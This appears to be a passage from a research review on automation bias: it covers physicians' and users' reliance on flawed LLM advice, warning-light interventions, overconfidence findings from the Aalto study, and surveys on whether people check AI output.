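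*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had much longer training than the students and pupils. They had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations were sound. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

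Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of each error, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well on the cases with sound advice as the first group did, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis would then still have been right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of a flawed recommendation was probably larger among those who did.

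These figures can't show whether the training worked, because everyone in the trial had taken the course. The trial compared trained physicians who received sound advice with trained physicians who received some flawed advice. It shows that doctors are still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but not how vulnerable they would have been without it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the harm, and if they would have lost 14, it made no difference. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the trial's aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias, which doesn't require an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also enrolled only people with AI training.

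The trial also had no group without AI advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the difference therefore combines the harm of flawed advice with the benefit of sound advice. Adding a group of untrained physicians and a group working without AI would have separated the effects, but would have required many more than 44 people.

### Telling physicians which answer to doubt

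Even after training, doctors have to work out for themselves which recommendations are wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried giving them hints in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and a score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

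According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry of the same title, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

The group with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Both groups were trained physicians who saw the same flawed recommendations, so the difference is a fair estimate of what the cues added to training. If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

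But the score covers all six cases, so part of the gain could have come from those where the AI was right. A physician who sees an orange light instead of a red one may be more willing to keep a correct recommendation she would otherwise have doubted, which is useful but isn't catching an error. Qazi and colleagues also gave the same people the accuracy figure and the lights, so the trial can't separate their effects. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, like a general warning, so only the light, which varies by case, could help a physician decide which recommendations to check.

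The lights also change who catches the error. When three other models flag a recommendation and a physician then rejects it, the models have detected the problem and the physician has confirmed it. She still needs medical knowledge, because a red light doesn't show what is wrong or what the right diagnosis is. A layperson with the same light could reject the recommendation but would have no diagnosis to replace it with, much like the Estonian students who rejected a wrong answer and then guessed.

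A chatbot's answers can also express doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

### When the signal is wrong

A warning light can stay off when the answer is false or turn red when the answer is right. Both problems are likely to be worse in a hospital than in the trial.

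The researchers planted the errors rather than using ones ChatGPT had made, so the three models behind the light had no particular reason to share them. But GPT-5.1, one of the three, repeated its own errors on Deutsch and Oca's physics problems in most trials, so it would often have been confident in errors it made naturally. The other two models may share some of these errors, since developers train language models on similar text.

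Averaging the models' confidence can also hide a useful disagreement between them. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If two models are 100% confident in a recommendation and the third is only 60% confident, the average is about 87% and the light is orange, even though one model is much less confident than the others.

The harm from a missed error depends on how the physician treats recommendations that have no red light. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a physician catches 40% of the errors when working without any signal and 80% when a red light prompts her to look closely.

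| | Light is red for 70% of errors | Light is red for 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No light | 20 errors caught | 20 |
| Light, and she checks the other answers as carefully as before | 34 | 26 |
| Light, and she stops checking the other answers | 28 | 12 |

Even a poor warning signal helps a user who keeps checking every answer. But if she would catch half of the errors alone and stops checking answers without a red light, the signal has to flag at least half of the errors for her to catch as many as before. Medical imaging gives some reason for concern, since radiologists looked less often, and for less time, at cancers that an AI had missed. According to the registry entry, Qazi and colleagues kept a standard safety warning on the screen even when the light was green, but people can easily stop noticing a warning that never changes.

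False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong, seven out of eight red lights would have been justified. If only 5% are wrong, as in the example above, the light turns red for 35 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones out of 1,000, so about one red light in four is justified. A physician who finds nothing wrong three times out of four may start to ignore the lights, or she may discard correct diagnoses because of them. The trial lasted one session of about 75 minutes, too short to show either habit forming.

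### What the more successful interventions had in common

The table leaves out the 44 physicians, because that trial compared kinds of advice and not kinds of help.

| Intervention | Compared with | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Main other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute text (Puppart and Aru) | General introduction to ChatGPT | 49% against 56%, not significant | 37% against 19% | Students felt better informed |
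| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | No workshop | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
| Videos on sycophancy (Koyuturk and colleagues) | Videos on general prompting | Not measured | Not measured | Less exact copying of users' errors, no better final rankings |
| Accuracy figure and warning light (Qazi and colleagues) | No cues, but the same kind of training | Not separated | Not separated | Scores 7.6 points higher |

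Only Puppart and Aru measured both rates separately, and they got the least encouraging result. The other interventions might have looked less successful if the researchers had also counted how often people rejected right answers. For instance, a workshop that doubles the number of follow-up questions pupils ask could lead some of them to argue a chatbot out of a correct answer.

The clearest difference is that telling people when to doubt AI generally helped, while telling them to doubt it in general usually did not. The Estonian text and the calls for scepticism in the image-classification experiments were general, and neither helped people judge better. The warning light concerned one recommendation at a time, and Chiang and Yin's text described a particular situation in which the AI does worse, and both helped. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text is an exception, since it was a general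 lesson but still reduced both kinds of mistake.

Practice may matter too. The French pupils tried out prompts, judged the replies and revised them, while the Estonian students only read. But the French workshop was also about 28 times as long as the Estonian lesson, its pupils were younger, and the researchers measured different things. Any of these differences could explain why only the French workshop worked. Medical educators have begun to combine instruction with practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

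People also need to be able to do the task. Physicians who look again at a flawed diagnosis can often find the right one, and the physics students who rejected GPT-5.1's wrong solutions could work out the answers themselves. When the Estonian students rejected an answer, they mostly couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. An hour of practice with that kind of puzzle might have helped them more than any lesson about ChatGPT. This is an inference across studies, because no trial here compared a lesson in the subject with a lesson about AI.

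Lack of motivation seems to be only part of why people miss AI errors. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with an AI model that was usually wrong. Paying people to be accurate raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. The paid participants had a reason to be careful but no guidance on which answers to doubt.

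These explanations are at most plausible, because there are only four or five experiments and they differ in almost every respect. The evidence is strongest for specific warnings, since it comes from a randomised trial and agrees with at least one earlier experiment, while the evidence for practice comes from a single school.

Lessons may also change people's view of their own skill more than the skill itself. After reading the four-minute text, the Estonian students rated themselves as better informed than the control group did about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely (3.4 out of 4 for using it wisely, compared with 2.8), but they still accepted about half of its wrong answers. Among the French pupils, neither their answers to a questionnaire about AI nor their ratings of how well they monitored their own thinking predicted how they did on the science problems (correlations of 0.01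 and 0.04).

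## Whether frequent and AI-literate users overrate their ability

The Estonian students' lesson seems to have raised their confidence more than their skill. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a 2025 press release that the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology republished, Robin Welsch of Aalto University claims more broadly that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". If he is right, a software developer who uses chatbots all day may be a poor judge of how well he catches their errors.

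The developer uses chatbots often, and he may also rate his knowledge of AI highly and do well on a test of it. These don't always go together, and self-ratings correlate only weakly with test scores. A study of people who call themselves AI-literate therefore doesn't show much about people who use AI a lot.

The developer may also overrate either his score or his ability to catch errors. He may think he solved 17 of 20 problems with ChatGPT's help when he solved 13, or that he catches most of a chatbot's errors when he catches a third. One mistake doesn't imply the other. If he copies all of ChatGPT's answers, knowing that it gets about two thirds of such problems right, he will estimate his score correctly without catching any errors.

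### Estimating a score and knowing which answers are wrong

Suppose three people each answer ten questions, get six right, and say after each answer how confident they are.

| | Estimated score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overestimation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 90% | 65% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 8 | 80% | 80% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Clara | 6 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |

Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual score. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well confidence tracks correctness. It is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that the person was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

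Anna and Ben overestimate their scores equally, but Anna would find all of her mistakes by rechecking the four answers she was least sure of. Clara estimates her score perfectly but doesn't know which of her answers are wrong. Anna's self-knowledge would be more useful than Clara's for deciding which of a chatbot's answers to check.

### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

The press release describes *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024). *Computers in Human Behavior* published the final version in October 2025, in a volume dated 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint. In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States attempted 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had GPT-4o in a window beside each problem and had to send it at least one message each time. They rated their confidence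 in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many problems they had solved.

The comparison group was 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. These people solved 9.45 problems on average. The second experiment had its own group without AI, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Solved (of 20) | Estimated | Overestimation |
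|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by nearly four points, but so did people who worked alone. ChatGPT users solved 3.6 more problems than people who worked alone, and their estimates were 3.5 higher. This gives no sign that ChatGPT increases overestimation. The first experiment did suggest an increase, since a statistical model put the bias of ChatGPT users at about twice that of the earlier test-takers. The second experiment is the better comparison because it recruited both groups for the same study and offered them the same bonus.

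ChatGPT users may have overrated ChatGPT more than themselves. After the first experiment, they guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems on its own. When the researchers ran it 100 times, it averaged 13.65, about four fewer. Working with ChatGPT doesn't seem to have raised users' opinion of their own reasoning, since their estimates of how many problems they would have solved without AI hardly changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 after it.

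Overestimation also isn't universal. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people in five groups, participants on average underestimated their scores on a final test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.93 points and those who had only used an AI assistant by 0.53, where the largest possible error was six points. The differences between the five groups could be due to chance.

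### What the Aalto study shows about catching errors

Fernandes and colleagues compared participants' scores with their estimates of those scores, which does not directly measure error spotting. They did not compare how many of ChatGPT's wrong answers participants rejected with how many they thought they had rejected. A participant could also notice an error and then choose another wrong option.

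The scores offer some indirect evidence of how well participants caught errors. In the first experiment, participants solved 0.7 fewer problems on average than ChatGPT did alone, so they must have lost more by rejecting right answers, or by slips, than they gained by correcting wrong ones. The 55% of participants reported to have done better than ChatGPT did not necessarily catch errors, because they only had to score 14 to beat its average of 13.65, and someone who copied every answer would often do that.

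Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 82.5% when right and 77.0% when wrong, and the average AUC was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence predicted correct answers no better than chance. In the second experiment, the average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, so again AI use made little difference.

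According to the press release, users were overconfident partly because most of them rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. But the preprint counts 11,944 prompts for 4,920 question attempts, about 2.4 each. Both could be true if a minority sent many messages, and some people may also have pasted a question and its answer options separately. After the researchers removed prompts that mostly repeated the question, 3,074 remained, about six for every ten attempts. This fits the general picture of people pasting in a problem and asking little else. By their own account, 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, and 22% used it only to check answers they had worked out themselves.

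The researchers did not vary how many prompts people sent, so these counts don't show that sending more would have made people better at judging their own scores.

### How strong is the link with AI literacy?

Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with a self-rating questionnaire, the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL). Its 31 statements cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI.

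| Correlation with overestimation | First experiment | Second experiment (ChatGPT users) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Only the correlations for technical understanding and the 0.14 correlation for critical appraisal were statistically significant. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone one standard deviation above average on technical understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 problems instead of the average 3.5. So "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" describes a difference of less than one problem out of 20. People who rated their technical understanding higher gave slightly higher estimates but did not score better.

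In the second experiment, people who rated their technical understanding higher had confidence that tracked correctness less well (r = −0.21 with AUC). The same correlation was −0.10 in the first experiment, which could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it matters more for catching errors than people overestimating their total score, because it concerns which answers they doubt.

The literacy score and the estimated score are both self-ratings, however, so they may both reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly. If this tendency correlated at 0.45 with each rating, the two ratings would correlate at about 0.20 even if knowing about AI had no effect on overconfidence. Participants also filled in the literacy questionnaire after the test, so people who thought they had done well may have rated their knowledge more generously.

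This explanation is incomplete, because the same tendency should raise all three literacy scores, yet practical application had almost no link with overestimation. People who know technical terms may be especially prone to overestimate their results, although the differences between three small correlations are weak evidence for that.

Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about AI may overrate their AI literacy. The result therefore shows only that people who consider themselves technically knowledgeable about AI overestimate their scores slightly more. Researchers would need to repeat the study with a test of AI knowledge to find out whether people who are knowledgeable do the same.

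### Does AI remove the Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of reasoning, grammar and humour overestimated themselves most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Their explanation was that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise whether they have done it well. This pattern is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, and according to the press release it "vanishes" when people use AI.

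It did not vanish from the averages in the first experiment, which the table groups by score.

| Problems solved | People | Average solved | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

In the preprint's averages, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by far the most. However, Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news report on the journal version, writes that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts.

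The claim that the effect disappears comes from a statistical model. Each person has a skill, θ, which gives the share of problems they solve on average. Their estimate depends on the same skill, a bias b that everyone in the group shares, and a noise factor σ:

share solved = Φ(θ)

share estimated = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ is the inverse of z, the function used to calculate d′, so it converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate. People overestimate themselves when b is above zero, and their estimates depend less on skill than they should when σ is above 1. Fernandes and colleagues count the two together as a Dunning-Kruger effect. In the first experiment, σ was about 1.01 for ChatGPT users and 1.78 for the earlier test-takers. In the second, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without.

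Putting the second experiment's values into the formula gives the estimates for three levels of skill.

| Solves on average (of 20) | Estimate without AI (b = 0.75, σ = 1.53) | Estimate with ChatGPT (b = 0.63, σ = 1.13) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 17.0 | 18.1 |

With ChatGPT, estimates rise more steeply with skill, and this is what the researchers mean by the effect disappearing. But someone who solves 6 problems still overestimates their score by 4.7, while someone who solves 16 overestimates by 2.1. People near the top of the scale have little room to overestimate, so this gap would remain even if σ were exactly 1.

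Regression to the mean also contributes to the pattern, because the lowest scorers have usually had bad luck that their estimates don't reflect. Luck probably matters more with ChatGPT because people who paste in the questions have similar skill at the task. If all 20 problems were equally hard, luck would account for about three quarters of the variance in ChatGPT users' scores in the second experiment and two fifths among people without AI. These are upper limits because real problems differ in difficulty. The model accounts for luck by separating skill from score, so it is better evidence than the table of averages.

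The model works less well when scores are bunched together. Nobody in the first experiment solved more than 16 problems, and over half solved 14, 15 or 16. So few people scored low or high that it is hard to tell how people's estimates of their own performance change with skill. In the second experiment, the 95% interval for σ ran from 0.93 to 1.36 with ChatGPT and from 1.18 to 1.96 without it. The effect may be weaker with AI but still exist.

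"Skill" in the model also means skill at solving problems with ChatGPT. The study did not test how well the ChatGPT users reasoned alone. A strong and a weak reasoner who both copy ChatGPT's answers will both solve about 13 problems and may both estimate 17. The weak reasoner may be much more mistaken about her own reasoning, but the data would not show it. Fernandes and colleagues recognise this, writing that AI may have made people equally skilled yet still unaware of how they performed.

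Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues against the popular idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. In his view, AI separates four things the older account treats as rising and falling together: the quality of people's work, how well they understand it, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how able they think they are. With AI, a student can hand in a better essay without understanding the subject better, and may judge her ability by the essay.

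This distinction is useful for error spotting, because understanding lets a person see that a polished answer is wrong. But Koch's paper is a synthesis by one independent researcher and reports no new experiment. It also presents the Aalto study as showing that the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI, whereas in that study's second experiment the gap was the same with and without AI.

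Overrating their own ability doesn't necessarily make people miss AI errors. Koch cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. Such people would probably reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Confidence in oneself can therefore have the opposite effect to confidence in the chatbot.

### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

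Capraro and two colleagues studied how an AI that is almost always wrong affects people's confidence. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically.

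The researchers chose these details because websites seldom describe them, so a model trained mostly on online text is likely to make something up. Step 3.5 Flash got them wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5 and other newer models often got them right, except on a question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

| | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
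| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Pooled experiments, no payment for accuracy |
| Declined to answer | 44% | 3% | One experiment with 310 people |
| Average confidence | 29.6% | 75.9% | One experiment, no payment for accuracy |

Without AI or payment, the share of people's answers that were "I don't know" or similar ranged from 17% to 44% across the experiments. It was lowest when the researchers asked for confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing. With AI and no payment, it was never above 6%.

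People without AI judged their own accuracy well on average. In the experiment that measured confidence, they were right 28% of the time and 29.6% confident. With AI, they were right 10% of the time and 75.9% confident. They also lost about two thirds of the correct answers they would have given alone, so the AI affected more than the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. On these terms, answering pays whenever one is more than 50% sure. People with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering nearly every question made sense to them. But only 17% of their answers were correct, and they lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without AI. Saying "I don't know" became rare because people felt sure and had no way of telling that the AI gets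 these questions wrong.

The experiments therefore don't show that people are overconfident whenever they use AI. If the model had been right 95% of the time, a confidence of 76% would have been too low. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They also did not compare frequent users with occasional ones or measure AI literacy, so the results don't show whether frequent users are more or less prone to overconfidence.

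### What Americans say about AI mistakes

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, of Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults from 8 to 14 May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. Seventy per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does.

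Using AI did not predict whether people thought it makes mistakes often or very often. The odds of thinking so were 0.92 times as high for people who used AI both at work and privately as for non-users (95% interval 0.62 to 1.37). But people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.64 times the odds of people who were not familiar with it (1.55 to 4.48).

This analysis counts everyone who uses AI, from rarely to very often, as a user. The result shows that users and non-users hold similar views, but it can't show whether someone who uses AI all day knows more about its mistakes than someone who tried it once. The analysis also controlled for how useful and exciting people found AI, although regular use may change both. Familiarity, too, was self-rated.

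The survey also asked, in an open question, whether people check the results. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, so "checking" may often mean rereading the answer. People may also overstate how careful they are.

People who say they check AI answers can still miss errors. They may check a date and overlook a false cause in the next sentence, or look up a claim and misread the source. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip checking when an answer contains only errors that are hard to see. One respondent wrote that they might not double-check if they were confident they knew the subject well enough to judge. This is reasonable for a doctor asking about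 her own specialty, but someone who overrates their knowledge skips the check that would have caught the error.

Another respondent had checked responses at first but had "become more trusting" of them after extended use. The survey has no figures on how checking changes with experience.

### Do frequent users overrate their error spotting?

Many users think they can judge AI answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of chatbot responses. Of all respondents, 16.2% were somewhat confident, 34.5% were moderately confident, and 44.7% were quite or extremely confident. Most participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was accurate, especially on familiar subjects. One said they could sometimes tell because an answer was put in a "weird way", but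 this would not help them spot errors in normal prose.

Experience may not correct such beliefs, because users may never learn of most of the errors they miss. Suppose the developer reads 1,000 answers a year, of which 80 are wrong, and he catches 24 of them. He later learns about six of the 56 he missed. He now knows of 30 errors, 24 of which he caught himself, so he may conclude that he catches 80% of errors when he actually catches 30%. If he used the chatbot ten times as much, he would know of 300 errors and have caught 240. His estimate would still be 80%, but he would have far more examples to support it.

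*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports findings consistent with this. Students mostly described invented citations and information. The paper suggests that they noticed these more easily, while flawed reasoning went unnoticed because detecting it takes subject knowledge. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 18% of participants said they had never experienced a hallucination, though some may have seen one without noticing it.

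Frequent use could also make people better judges of their own skill when they find out about errors. A programmer whose code crashes learns that the AI's answer was wrong, and after enough crashes she may lower her opinion of her own checking. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an advisor's bad record made people warier only when they learned the correct answers. How often people use AI may therefore matter less than how often they find out about its errors.

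Two studies come close to testing whether frequent users overrate their ability. In one, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of answers were right, but belief that an answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher.

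Frequent users seem to overrate their answers in the study by Hümmer and colleagues, but it had no comparison group, and the group of participants changed between surveys. The researchers asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct, so the two percentages may describe different people. They also did not test whether participants would catch wrong AI answers.

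In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), participants tried to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. They did little better than chance and were much more confident than accurate, but familiarity with language models predicted neither accuracy nor confidence. Spotting AI-written text is a different task from spotting AI errors.

| | People compared by | What people judged about themselves | What researchers measured |
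|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy | Number of problems solved, confidence in each answer | Problems solved |
| Capraro's experiments | Not compared | Confidence in each answer | Correct answers |
| Kelley and colleagues | Any use of AI, self-rated familiarity | Whether they check | Nothing beyond the survey answers |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Not compared | Whether the answer was right | Correct answers |
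| *Hidden Persuaders* | Familiarity with language models | Confidence in spotting AI-written reviews | AI-written reviews spotted |

None of these studies provides direct evidence that frequent users overrate their ability to catch AI errors. A search found no studies that ask people to predict how many AI errors they will catch, measure how many they do catch, and compare the results by frequency of use, although some may exist. The claim is inferred from overestimated scores, small correlations with self-rated literacy, and the general reason that people don't count the errors they miss. It is plausible, but heavy users could easily turn out to be no worse at judging themselves than anyone else.

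To test this directly, researchers would show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and tell them how many are wrong. People would predict how many of the wrong answers they will flag, then judge every answer. The researchers would also need to test people's knowledge of AI and count the right answers they wrongly flag. Usage logs would measure how often people use AI more accurately than their own recall.
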